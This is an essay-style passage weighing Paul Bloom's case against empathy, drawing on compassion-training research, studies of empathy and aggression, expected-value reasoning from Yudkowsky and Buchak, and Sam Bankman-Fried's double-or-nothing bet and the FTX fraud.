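Bloom wants compassion to motivate us to help others, which works only if we can feel compassion without empathy. If caring about a stranger always begins with sharing some of her pain, anyone who gave up empathy would also lose the motive to help. Bloom's main evidence that compassion doesn't require empathy comes from the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues, who trained people in both.

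Bloom came across this research by accident, after recognising Matthieu Ricard in a London hotel lobby. Ricard is a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist whom the press had called the happiest man alive. Over tea, Bloom felt awkward telling a monk that he was writing a book against empathy, but Ricard replied that the idea was "too obvious to write about".

### A monk in the scanner

Ricard had reached this view partly by lying in a brain scanner for Tania Singer's group. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) describes how he meditated on starving and neglected children in an orphanage he had seen in a documentary the day before. When he meditated with compassion, he reported warmth, concern and a wish for their suffering to end. Activity rose in regions that researchers connect with reward and pleasant feelings, but not in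 the network that usually responds to other people's pain. When the researchers asked him only to share the children's pain, that network responded, and he found the experience very distressing. He felt better only after returning to compassion.

So Ricard, at least, seems able to have compassion without empathy. But he had practised for decades, and he wasn't a neutral subject, since he later co-wrote the group's main training study.

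### A week of sharing pain, then a week of compassion

In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013), one group trained in empathy for about a week and then in compassion for another, while a control group spent both weeks on memory training. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first group had 25 women and the control group had 28, and that the researchers didn't assign them at random.

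*The Compassionate Brain* (Klimecki and Singer, 2017) describes the training. Each week had a full day of teaching, then evening classes and practice at home. In the empathy week, people imagined others who were suffering and tried to feel the suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". In the compassion week, they practised kindness and good wishes towards people who were suffering. The control group learned to remember lists by placing each item along an imagined route through Zurich, for example picturing a carrot singing on the stage of the opera house.

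Before the training and after each week, the participants lay in a scanner and watched short clips from news footage and documentaries. Some showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and others showed people walking or talking. After each clip, participants rated their empathy and their positive and negative feelings.

The empathy week increased people's empathy but also made them feel worse, even when they watched the everyday clips. Activity rose in the anterior insula, the region that responded in the Zurich football fans, and in part of the cingulate cortex that also responds to pain. After the compassion week, negative feelings returned to their original level and positive feelings increased. Activity rose in other regions, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which researchers associate with reward and affection.

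These results support Bloom less than they seem to. Tania Singer distinguishes healthy empathy, in which you know that the pain belongs to someone else, from empathic distress, in which you partly lose that distinction and want to get away. People who spend a week trying to feel others' suffering as their own are practising something close to empathic distress, which hardly anyone who defends empathy recommends.

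Everyone in the emotional training did the empathy training first. No group rested for a week after the empathy training, so the low mood might have lifted without any compassion training.

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by leaving out the empathy week. Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, in *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, compared 28 women who trained only in compassion with 30 who trained in memory. The compassion group felt more positive when they watched clips of people suffering, but they didn't feel any less bad. Bloom describes compassion as caring about people without suffering oneself, and these women apparently did both at once. Some of what they felt may have been sorrow for the people in the clips rather than shared pain, and the ratings can't separate the two. The researchers had also encouraged them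 to use their training while they watched, so the results show what people could do on request, not how they would react unprompted.

The brain evidence also separates compassion from empathy less clearly than the training study suggests. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering of Self and Others in Conflicts* describes a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies of compassion that found consistent activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex, the regions the empathy week had affected. The meta-analysis didn't find consistent activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, perhaps because few of the studies used the kind of meditation that Klimecki and her colleagues taught.

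### Do trained people help more?

People may feel warmer towards others without doing anything to help them. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) measured helping with a computer treasure hunt. Two players follow separate paths through a maze towards treasure worth real money. When a gate blocks one player, the other can use up one of her own scarce keys to open it. Helping increased among 27 people who had trained in compassion, but not among 32 who had trained in memory.

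The increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. The usual two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. The women in the earlier compassion experiment also played this game as part of their sessions, so the two papers seem to describe largely the same people, and the result isn't independent of the brain research.

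The ReSource project tested the idea on a much larger scale. Tania Singer's group recruited 332 adults, mostly in Germany, with no meditation experience. Ninety only took the tests. The others did one or more three-month courses, each with a retreat, weekly classes and about half an hour of practice a day. One course trained attention, another trained care, gratitude and compassion, and a third trained people to take others' perspectives, a form of cognitive empathy.

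In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (2018), Böckler, Tusche and colleagues combined several measures of altruism into one score, including donations to real charities, gifts to strangers in economic games and helping in the treasure hunt. The score rose reliably after the compassion course but not after the other two. The effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations depending on the comparison.

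This is the best evidence that compassion training makes people more generous. It also fits Bloom's point, taken from Hume, that we need an emotional push before we act, because three months of learning to understand other people didn't reliably make people more altruistic. But it fits less well with a claim in Bloom's Carnegie talk, where he cited work by the psychologist David DeSteno in which mindfulness meditation made people kinder to strangers, possibly by quietening their empathy. The ReSource course on attention, which was the closest to mindfulness, had no reliable effect on altruism. Böckler and her colleagues point out that many mindfulness teachers add exercises in kindness, which might explain the difference.

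All three courses led participants to describe themselves as more helpful, but the people whose descriptions improved most were no more likely than others to have become more generous in the tests (the correlation was −0.02).

Some of the benefit of compassion training may come from expecting it to work. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues tested this in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (2021). They randomly assigned 57 people to three groups for four weeks. Every day, all of them heard a true story about someone who was suffering, and one group also did about 20 minutes of guided compassion meditation. A second group used a saltwater nasal spray, believing that it contained the hormone oxytocin and would make them more compassionate. The third group only listened to the stories.

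Before and after the four weeks, participants could donate some of their earnings to charities that helped the people in the stories. The meditators' average donation rose by $8.17 relative to that of the group who only listened, largely because the listeners had become less generous. The meditators' own donations didn't reliably increase. The $5.95 difference between the meditators and the people with the spray was small enough to be chance. Meditation did increase compassionate feelings more than the spray did, so expectation probably wasn't the whole explanation.

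*Compassion training alters altruism and neural responses to suffering* (2013), a study from another laboratory, had a clearer result. People who had trained in compassion gave more money to the victim of an unfair exchange, whom they had not met during the training.

None of these experiments tested whether sharing pain makes people help less. Leiberg and her colleagues compared compassion training with memory training, and the ReSource project had no course in sharing pain. Bloom told his audience that empathy exhausts people while compassion "charges you up" and makes them better helpers. Modest evidence supports his claim about compassion, but his claim about empathy relies mostly on how 25 women felt after one demanding week.

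Recent work from the ReSource project doesn't fill this gap, because much of it concerns stress and health. In her 2025 review, Tania Singer reports that the compassion and perspective-taking courses both reduced the hormonal response to a stressful social situation, so this benefit isn't specific to compassion training. *Differential increase of hippocampal subfield volume after socio-affective mental training relates to reductions in diurnal cortisol* links the compassion course to changes in a brain region involved in memory and to lower levels of a stress hormone. For Bloom's purposes, it would be more useful if another laboratory repeated the two-week sequence and measured helping after each week.

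### Do they come as a package?

Some respondents to Bloom's 2014 essay thought that compassion and empathy are inseparable. Bloom rejected this in his final response, which the Boston Review published as *Understanding Does Not Require Feeling*.

Bloom's later study with Jordan and Amir supports him up to a point. Their questionnaires separated empathy from concern for others. People with more concern behaved more generously and cooperatively, while empathy either made no difference or went with less generosity.

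But things we can measure separately may still depend on each other. People who stop exercising, for example, lose fitness. The questionnaires also may not have cleanly separated concern from sharing other people's feelings. One statement that counted towards concern was "I am often touched by things that I see happen", and someone who is touched by a widow's grief may be sharing a little of it.

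Tania Singer's own account partly supports both sides. She says that untrained people who see suffering typically feel empathy before compassion, whereas experts such as Ricard can go straight to compassion. If she is right, people can feel compassion without first feeling empathy, but most people usually don't, including most donors, who have not spent decades meditating.

Bloom can reply that even if empathy usually comes before compassion, it may not be necessary, since we can care about people who haven't been born yet. At the Carnegie Council he gave the example of climate change, where he thinks we are motivated by honest concern for millions or billions of future people. But in the same answer he said that "nobody cares about global warming" at a gut level, because there is no child to point to. This suggests that compassion can motivate people without empathy, but not very strongly.

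Compassion might also depend on empathy over a lifetime, even if it doesn't on each occasion, as some of the doctors who disagreed with Bloom believed. Training studies can't test this, because the volunteers had presumably been feeling empathy since childhood. Prinz used autistic people as an example of moral development with reduced empathy, but the example now looks doubtful. According to Tania Singer's review, autistic people have difficulty working out what others think, but their emotional empathy appears normal once researchers allow for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that often accompanies autism.

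### Compassion has favourites too

Even if Bloom is right that compassion can be separated from empathy, he still has to show that it is the better guide, and several psychologists doubt that it is. Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on Bloom's article "Empathy and Its Discontents", agree with him that empathy is biased, but they argue that much of the research he cites measured something closer to compassion. In their own experiments, whose findings are now in dispute, people gave less to several children than to one, which they attributed to a drop in compassion. They consider the two feelings "equally poor without the guidance of deliberative analysis".

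The same problem came up in the studies of Sheri Summers, the football fans and the hot sauce, where researchers measured concern or tenderness and Bloom blamed empathy. *Feeling No Pain*, a review of his book in The American Scholar, criticizes him for doing this throughout. When people act in a way he finds irrational, such as sending presents to Newtown, he assumes they felt empathy, and when they act reasonably he calls it compassion. If he chooses the label after seeing the result, no result can count against compassion.

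Västfjäll and his colleagues also complain that Bloom's definition of compassion shifts. In one place it is a positive feeling towards others and a wish for them to do well, in another it is "a more distanced love", and in the study with Jordan it is close to what Batson calls empathic concern. These kinds of compassion could have different biases. A general wish for people to do well might cover a million strangers, but being touched by things one sees happen is limited to what one sees.

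The compassion training that Klimecki and her colleagues used does address the charge of favouritism. People direct kind wishes first at someone they love, then at themselves, a friend, a stranger, a difficult person and finally everyone, so they practise being impartial, which may help. The ReSource altruism score included a measure of how quickly people's generosity declined towards those less close to them. But Böckler and her colleagues report the effect on the combined score, so this isn't direct evidence that favouritism shrank. Persson and Savulescu could also ask why nobody has tried the same exercise with empathy, starting with a friend's pain and working outwards to a stranger's.

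Bloom's safest reply, which he can also make about Sheri Summers, is that reasoning should choose the act. Västfjäll and his colleagues partly agree, but they warn that calculation has its own biases. For example, people often prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300 because they pay attention to the proportion. The researchers also think a biased emotion can be useful. After seeing the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who lay dead on a Turkish beach, some people might start a monthly donation and keep paying long after the feeling had gone. The picture of one victim would then help many people the donor never saw.

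### Doctors, burnout and a flatter life

Bloom's advice is most practical for people who face suffering every day. He says that for doctors, feeling patients' pain is "nothing but a minus" and leads to burnout. Tania Singer also attributes burnout to feeling others' pain. She proposes replacing the common term "compassion fatigue" with "empathic distress fatigue", because in her research compassion makes people more resilient.

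Diane Rosenstein, a former director of social work at a city hospital, told Bloom at the Carnegie Council that the young doctors who burned out at her hospital were the ones who *didn't* feel the "surge" that comes from really being there with somebody. Those who still enjoyed listening to patients' stories, she said, kept working into their sixties and seventies. Bloom agreed, and described a friend, a clinical psychologist, who sees deeply troubled patients all day and finds it invigorating.

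Bloom and Rosenstein may not have disagreed much, since Rosenstein also said that a patient doesn't want the doctor to feel the pain. But her account doesn't fit neatly with Bloom's preference for understanding over feeling, because the surge she described is a feeling. Her account is also compatible with the view of doctors who say they need to feel a little of what the patient is going through. A doctor who shares a patient's fear for a few seconds and then concentrates on helping is following the sequence that Tania Singer considers normal. We can learn little about such a doctor from the training study, because its participants spent a week trying to feel as much pain as they could. Researchers would learn more by following new doctors for several years and recording how much they share patients' feelings, how much they care, and who leaves.

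Eric Schwitzgebel has a different worry, which would remain even if giving up empathy made everyone kinder and less tired. He asks what we would hope to find on a planet so far away that it could never affect us. He would hope for a society with loves and hates, victories and losses, great achievements and great failures. A planet with only serene sages, who have rational compassion but no empathy or anger, seems to him a lesser world. He admits he doesn't know how to argue for this and can only invite others to share the thought.

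People who share it can still accept Bloom's advice about charity, because he values empathy as a source of pleasure and objects to it only as a moral guide. The women who did the compassion training felt as bad as before about other people's suffering but also felt something warmer, so the training seems to have widened their range of emotion. Schwitzgebel's objection applies more to Bloom's statement that we would be "better off without" empathy than to what Klimecki and her colleagues taught.

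### Are people with little empathy cruel?

Many people would fear that the world would become more violent if empathy disappeared. Psychopaths lack empathy, and *The Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* describes a consensus among scholars that empathy plays a key role in reducing aggression, though it adds that studies haven't always confirmed this. Bloom told his Carnegie audience that dozens or perhaps hundreds of studies had looked for a link between low empathy and aggression and had found "no connection at all".

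That claim is too strong. The main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis by the psychologists Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, found a weak correlation rather than none.

Suppose the correlation is −0.1 and both traits follow a bell curve. Differences in empathy would then account for 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. Of every 100 people in the less empathic half of the population, about 53 would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 47 of every 100 in the more empathic half. Bloom joked that he couldn't use an empathy test to work out which member of the audience was likely to steal his wallet on the way out, and he would be right if the correlation were this weak.

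The same correlation makes more difference at the extremes of empathy, though. Someone whose empathy is two standard deviations below average would have about a 7 per cent chance of being among the most aggressive 5 per cent of people. For someone two standard deviations above average, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Most people with very little empathy would still not be especially aggressive, but they would be more than twice as likely to be as people with a great deal of empathy.

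An average can also hide differences between kinds of aggression. *Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* found that young people who used planned aggression to get what they wanted tended to have less empathy, but found no reliable link for those who lashed out when provoked. Bloom thinks poor self-control explains much violent crime better than low empathy does. That explanation fits a boy who hits back when provoked better than it fits one who spends a week planning how to humiliate a classmate.

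Some forms of empathy may even go with more aggression. Mahmoudi, Nakhostin-Ansari and colleagues (2022), in *Are all types of empathy associated with lower aggression in athletes?*, surveyed 492 Iranian athletes and found that those who became more distressed by other people's troubles reported more aggression of both kinds. If distress is associated with more aggression and other parts of empathy with less, the overall correlation between empathy and aggression will look small even though each part matters.

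The link looks stronger in *Social cognition in aggressive offenders*, which compared people with and without a history of aggression. Higher scores on one aggression questionnaire were correlated with less empathy (r = −0.34) and less compassion (r = −0.36). Aggression wasn't linked to how well people understood others' minds, which supports Bloom's view that understanding is equally useful to the kind and the cruel. But combining two such different groups tends to make correlations larger, and a second questionnaire showed no reliable link with either feeling. Because the more aggressive people had less of both, we can't tell from this study whether they were aggressive because they didn't share others' pain or because they didn't care about it.

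Bloom also said that among psychopaths, low empathy has "zero predictive power" for bad behaviour, but that past aggression and lack of self-control do predict it. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that low empathy is harmless. Nearly all psychopaths have little empathy, so low empathy can't do much to distinguish the violent ones from the rest, just as height doesn't help much in predicting who will score most on a professional basketball team.

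All of these studies compare different people. Someone who has had little empathy since birth may have learned other ways to control himself, such as following rules strictly or thinking about punishment. A person who relied on empathy for thirty years and then trained herself out of it might not have those habits, and we can't predict how she would behave from a correlation.

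## Saving 400 lives for certain or 500 with a chance of failure

Bloom wants us to use reasoning to decide how to help, whatever feeling makes us want to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the web forum LessWrong, thinks much of that reasoning is multiplication. He argued for this in a 2008 blog post, "Circular Altruism", which he later revised under the title *Feeling Moral*.

Suppose a disease is killing people and you have the resources for only one of two plans. The first saves 400 lives for certain. The second has a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 people and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky says most people choose the first plan. He thinks they are wrong because the second saves 450 people on average (0.9 × 500).

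He then describes the same plans by how many people would die. With 500 people in danger, the first plan lets 100 die for certain, while the second has a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 10 per cent chance that all 500 do. He says most people now choose the second plan. Someone who was shocked at gambling with lives is now shocked at condemning 100 people to certain death, though no patient's chances have changed.

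Yudkowsky concludes that our comfort or discomfort with a plan shouldn't count when lives are at stake, and that we should "shut up and multiply".

This isn't yet an argument against empathy, because nobody in the example has a name or a face, and the feelings that change are relief at a sure rescue and dread of a sure loss. In *Discarding empathy to save the world*, the blogger Jacob Falkovich (2016) advised people who have decided to improve the world to set empathy aside when choosing how to do it. One reader asked why he had singled out empathy, since love, loyalty and duty to one's father distort such choices too. The reader added that anyone with an explicit definition of the good could ignore every emotion equally. Yudkowsky's argument also covers emotions in general, so it applies to compassion as much as to empathy.

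### The disease problem

Yudkowsky gives no figures for how many people switch. The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described by the lives they would save, and another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described by deaths:

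| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds that nobody is: 28% chose it |
| Deaths | 400 people die: 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's choices caused only by the wording of the options. It has replicated much better than the result of the Rokia experiment. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

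The two wordings may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly". If people read the numbers as minimums, it makes sense to switch, because more than 200 might be saved under the first wording and more than 400 might die under the second. Yudkowsky's first wording can be misread the same way because it doesn't mention the 100 people who die. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin later still found the framing effect after removing the ambiguity.

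Even if the students did contradict each other, multiplication can't show which group was right, because both programmes save 200 people on average. A student who chose the certain programme under both wordings would be consistent, and so would one who gambled under both. The experiment is good evidence that feelings about risk can depend on wording, but Yudkowsky still has to explain why we should choose by the average.

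### Why go by the average?

One reason to gamble is that it tends to save more lives when the choice is repeated. If 100 towns each face Yudkowsky's choice and all take the certain plan, 40,000 people live. If all gamble, about 45,000 do. The chance that gambling saves fewer than 40,000 is less than one in a thousand, provided that failure in one town doesn't make failure in another more likely. A donor may make only a few large gifts in her life, but thousands of other donors are making similar choices, and together they will save more lives if each chooses the option that saves more on average.

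The patients' own interests are a reason to take the gamble even if the choice is made only once. If nobody knows which 400 people the first plan would save, each of the 500 has an 80 per cent chance of surviving under it and a 90 per cent chance under the second, so every one of them should want the gamble. Someone who picks the certain plan for them has a clearer conscience but lowers each patient's chance of survival.

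The gamble no longer improves everyone's chances if people know who would be left out of the safer plan. Suppose the plan that saves 400 for certain can't reach a village where 100 of the patients live. The gamble raises the villagers' chances of survival from nothing to 90 per cent, but lowers everyone else's from 100 per cent to 90. It still saves 450 people on average, but a person who cares about the 400 can object to it without having misunderstood the numbers.

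### From one person to a billion

"Shut up and multiply" also means multiplying by the number of people. Nate Soares, another writer in Yudkowsky's circle, defended this in his 2014 essay "On Caring". A star as big as a million Earths feels big to him, but one as big as a billion Earths would feel almost the same. He thinks his sense of caring, which he calls his "care-o-meter", works for about 150 people and can't register billions. So he advises people to act on the actual size of the world's problems without waiting to feel it, much as a brave person acts without waiting for the fear to go.

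There is evidence that people's concern hardly rises with the number of victims, and Soares also thinks no amount of training could fix this. Someone who felt a billion times worse about a billion deaths than about one couldn't function. *A million is made out of a million ones* makes the same point about sadness, which is almost never as great as the events call for. Compassion has this limit too, because someone can feel goodwill towards all of humanity but can't feel a billion times more of it than she does towards her neighbour.

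Soares's main example is a student called Daniel, whom a fundraiser stops in the street after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Daniel imagines finding one oiled bird on a beach and decides that he would give three minutes or $3 to clean it. Thousands of birds need cleaning, so he multiplies and finds that he should be willing to give at least two months of hard work or $50,000.

Then he thinks about factory farms, hunger and war, and realises that he can't spend $3 on every bird, because the money would do more good elsewhere. The $3 he multiplied felt right when he was thinking about one bird and had nothing else to pay for. Considering everything else he cares about gives him a good reason to rank the causes, but he no longer knows how much a bird is worth to him in dollars.

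Yudkowsky takes the arithmetic to an extreme, arguing that if hiccups are bad at all, then some vast number of people having hiccups must be worse than one person being slowly torn apart by sharks. He says anyone who denies this has incoherent preferences. But a person could consistently rank preventing agony above preventing any number of hiccups, on the grounds that nobody with hiccups suffers anything like what the sharks' victim suffers.

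People accept tiny risks of terrible injury for trivial benefits all the time, for instance when they drive across town to save a few dollars. If no number of small benefits could outweigh one catastrophe, as this view holds, a city whose residents make millions of such trips would have to stop them. Most donors never need to settle whether small benefits can add up in this way. Yudkowsky's practical example compares a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with mosquito nets that would prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 per death prevented. Both options save lives, so someone who rejects the argument about hiccups can still prefer the nets.

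### Dividing instead

In a 2010 post called "Shut Up and Divide?", Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum, described how the argument could run backwards. Other members were fascinated by the case of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder and whom many of them believed innocent. Dai wondered why he felt so little interest. He realised that he had started from his weak concern for humanity as a whole and concluded that it made no sense to care much about one person he happened to hear about.

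Suppose a woman would pay $100 to save a stranger in front of her but only $1,000 to save a million strangers abroad. Yudkowsky would have her multiply the $100 by a million, which gives $100 million. Under Dai's method, she would divide the $1,000 by a million and pay a tenth of a cent for the stranger in front of her. Both answers are consistent. Dai observed that each way of changing one's emotions seemed to have worked for the person who tried it, and he asked what principle could decide between them. He also raised the possibility of leaving our feelings inconsistent.

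One reason to trust the feeling for one person more is that it varies more with what is at stake. The woman would feel more concern for the stranger in front of her if he were badly hurt and less if he had only twisted an ankle, while her concern for the million people would be much the same if there were two million. Her concern for the stranger may still be too strong, though, because he is standing there.

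The Chinese philosopher Mengzi (Mencius) recommended something close to multiplication more than two thousand years ago. He discusses a king who sees a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice, can't bear to watch, and orders his servants to use a sheep instead. Mengzi points out that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He tells the king to extend the same kindness to his own people, who need it more, rather than to become consistent by killing the ox. Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts this with the Golden Rule, which starts from how you would want others to treat you, whereas Mengzi starts from your existing concern for those nearby. Schwitzgebel leaves open how well either method broadens people's care in practice.

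Mengzi's method assumes that the king was right about the ox, which Dai would question. It also means that multiplication has to start from a feeling for one individual, as does Persson and Savulescu's reflective empathy. Bloom could say that a belief in the value of one life could replace that feeling, but someone who had never felt anything for anyone might find it hard to say why a life was worth $100 and not a tenth of a cent.

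Dai's challenge makes little difference to a donor choosing between charities, though. Whether she multiplies or divides, she values a hundred lives a hundred times as much as one. Her method affects how much she gives, but not which charity she should choose. If she divides and gives only $20 a year, she still has the same reason as Yudkowsky to send that $20 where it will save the most people.

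### Caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak disputes the other step, multiplying by probability. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about an option's average result and also about how its possible results are spread out, especially how bad the worst one is. Yudkowsky notes that the five-hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first, which rules out the usual explanation for caution, that each extra unit of something matters less. On Buchak's view, a cautious person can agree that all the lives are equally valuable and still prefer to be sure of saving some.

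In Buchak's theory, people weigh the chance of doing better than the worst result. If a plan saves *N* people with probability *p* and otherwise saves nobody, its expected value is *p* × *N*. She replaces *p* with *r(p)*, where the function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. A fairly cautious person might square the probability, so that a 90 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.81.

The textbook chapter *Expected Utility Maximization* offers a more extreme choice than Yudkowsky's. One charity would save a single patient for certain. Another would give 1,000 people an old medicine that has a 1 per cent chance of working, and it would work for all of them or for none. Here is how the cautious person would see all three choices:

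| Choice | Saved for certain | Gamble's average | Gamble's value to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's plans | 400 | 450 | 405 |
| The disease problem | 200 | 200 | 67 |
| One patient or the old medicine | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

So she agrees with Yudkowsky about his own example, if only just, and turns down the other two gambles. She would also give the same answers if the plans were worded in terms of deaths. Buchak defends steady caution, which is quite different from the feelings that made students switch. (With a more cautious weighting, cubing the probability, Yudkowsky's gamble would be worth only 365 people and she would take the certain plan. But then she would be choosing it against the interests of all 500 patients, each of whom has a better chance with the gamble.)

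The old medicine is risky only because it works for everyone or for no one. If each of the 1,000 patients had an independent 1 per cent chance of recovery, it would still save ten people on average, but the chance of saving nobody would be about 0.004 per cent. Even a very cautious donor could then choose it. Many real programmes are closer to this second case, because they help large numbers of people whose chances are at least partly independent.

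In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith argues for taking good gambles even when we will probably lose. He would rather flip a coin that saves five people on heads than save one for certain, and he would rather flip a coin that saves 15 on heads than save five for certain. Suppose he takes the first flip and, if he wins, trades saving the five for the second flip. He has then exchanged one certain life for a one in four chance of saving 15 people. He argues that if each exchange was sensible, the whole gamble must be too, even though it fails three times out of four.

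The argument works on people who would accept both exchanges. Buchak's cautious person would accept only the first, because she values an even chance of saving 15 people at 3.75 lives, which is less than the five she would already save. Carlsmith says he prefers the coin flip, and many people will agree, but those who disagree aren't making an arithmetic mistake.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

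Sam Bankman-Fried had no such caution, at least in theory. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became effective altruism's most famous donor. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity in the movement, introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of money committed to its causes.

In January 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried recorded an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Cowen asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, should be neutral about risks to social welfare, caring only about the average result. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play and keep playing, double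 or nothing.

He never quite said that he would keep playing, though people often report that he did. He first wanted to be sure that the two Earths wouldn't interact, since the people of one might have settled the other anyway, and he asked how anyone could know that the game was what it seemed. But he accepted "the pure hypothetical", and when Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

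Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. It also multiplies the chance that anything is left by 0.51:

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the average is 22 per cent better than at the start, but there is a 99.88 per cent chance that everyone is dead. Nearly all of the average comes from the roughly 1-in-840 chance of ending up with 1,024 Earths. One more round always raises the average by another 2 per cent, so someone who follows the average at every step never stops. That player will certainly lose everything in the end, which makes the average outcome of the whole plan zero.

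Cowen had in mind the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game whose average prize is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried told him that expected value gets confusing with infinities but works well with finite numbers. But every number in the table is finite, and the bet still looks mad by the tenth round.

The reasons for taking Yudkowsky's gamble are also reasons to refuse Cowen's. If a hundred towns each took Yudkowsky's gamble, their losses would average out, because a failure in one town wouldn't affect the others. Bankman-Fried would stake everything in each round, so a single loss would end the game. In Yudkowsky's example, every patient's chance of survival rises from 80 to 90 per cent. In Cowen's, everyone alive goes from being safe to having a 51 per cent chance of survival, and the people who gain are those on a second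 Earth who wouldn't otherwise exist. Buchak's cautious person would refuse even the first round, which she would value at 0.52 of an Earth. So someone can multiply lives by probabilities in Yudkowsky's case without having to accept Cowen's game.

Bankman-Fried's question about how anyone could know the odds also deserved more attention than he gave it. If the true chance of success were 49 per cent instead of 51, each round would lower the average by 2 per cent. Nobody could estimate the odds of such an event that accurately, and people make much larger errors when estimating what real charities achieve.

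### What the fraud at FTX shows

FTX collapsed ten months after the interview. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). The appeals court said he had assured customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political donations and investments, and had falsified records to conceal this.

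Kaplan saw a link with the bet. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a courtroom reporter's account of the sentencing, in which Kaplan called Bankman-Fried a man "willing to flip a coin" on whether life on earth continued. That is blunter than anything in the interview, but Kaplan had also heard testimony from Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm. She said he had told her he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if winning would make it more than twice as good.

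The bet can't explain the crime by itself. Bankman-Fried's customers hadn't agreed to gamble, and he lied to them about what he was doing with their money. Many people have stolen deposits without any theory of expected value. Plenty of donors follow cost-effectiveness estimates without stealing, and one case can't show that the theory makes people more likely to steal. Some of the spending, such as the property, is also hard to describe as altruism.

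The loss does not prove that Bankman-Fried miscalculated, because a good bet can lose. The theft would have been wrong even if every investment had paid off. Kaplan took a similar view when he refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the possibility that some customers and investors would get money back.

The case does show that a calculation gives little protection when one person chooses what goes into it. Suppose a trader calculates that $1 billion of deposits has a 60 per cent chance of becoming $2 billion for charity. The average is $1.2 billion, which looks like a gain of $200 million. If he leaves out the harm to customers when the bet fails, the chance that investigators catch him and the damage to every charity that took his money, the bet will seem worth making. He also wants to make it, so he has little reason to look for what he left out. 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried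 as a positive example of an ambitious career, and withdrew its endorsement within days of the collapse.

More empathy might not have helped, since FTX's customers were a huge crowd of strangers, but a simple rule against taking other people's money would have. Bankman-Fried saw the use of simple rules in at least one part of his life. He told Cowen that he had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happily, but that he had spent six months trying to decide meal by meal and kept ending up with a steak and cheese sandwich. He found it much easier to give up meat altogether. A utilitarian can defend honesty in the same way, as a rule that does more good than recalculating whenever you're tempted to break it.

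### Can psychology discredit an intuition?

Many people would say that stealing is wrong in itself, even when it does more good than harm. Some defenders of calculation reply that psychology gives us reason to distrust such convictions. Peter Singer argued this in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), as did the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008).

Both rely on a pair of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, you can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch, but most think it would be wrong to push the man, although one person dies and five live either way. When Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001, cases like the footbridge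 produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. In later experiments, about a third of people approved of pushing the man, compared with about 60 per cent when a switch would drop him through a trapdoor.

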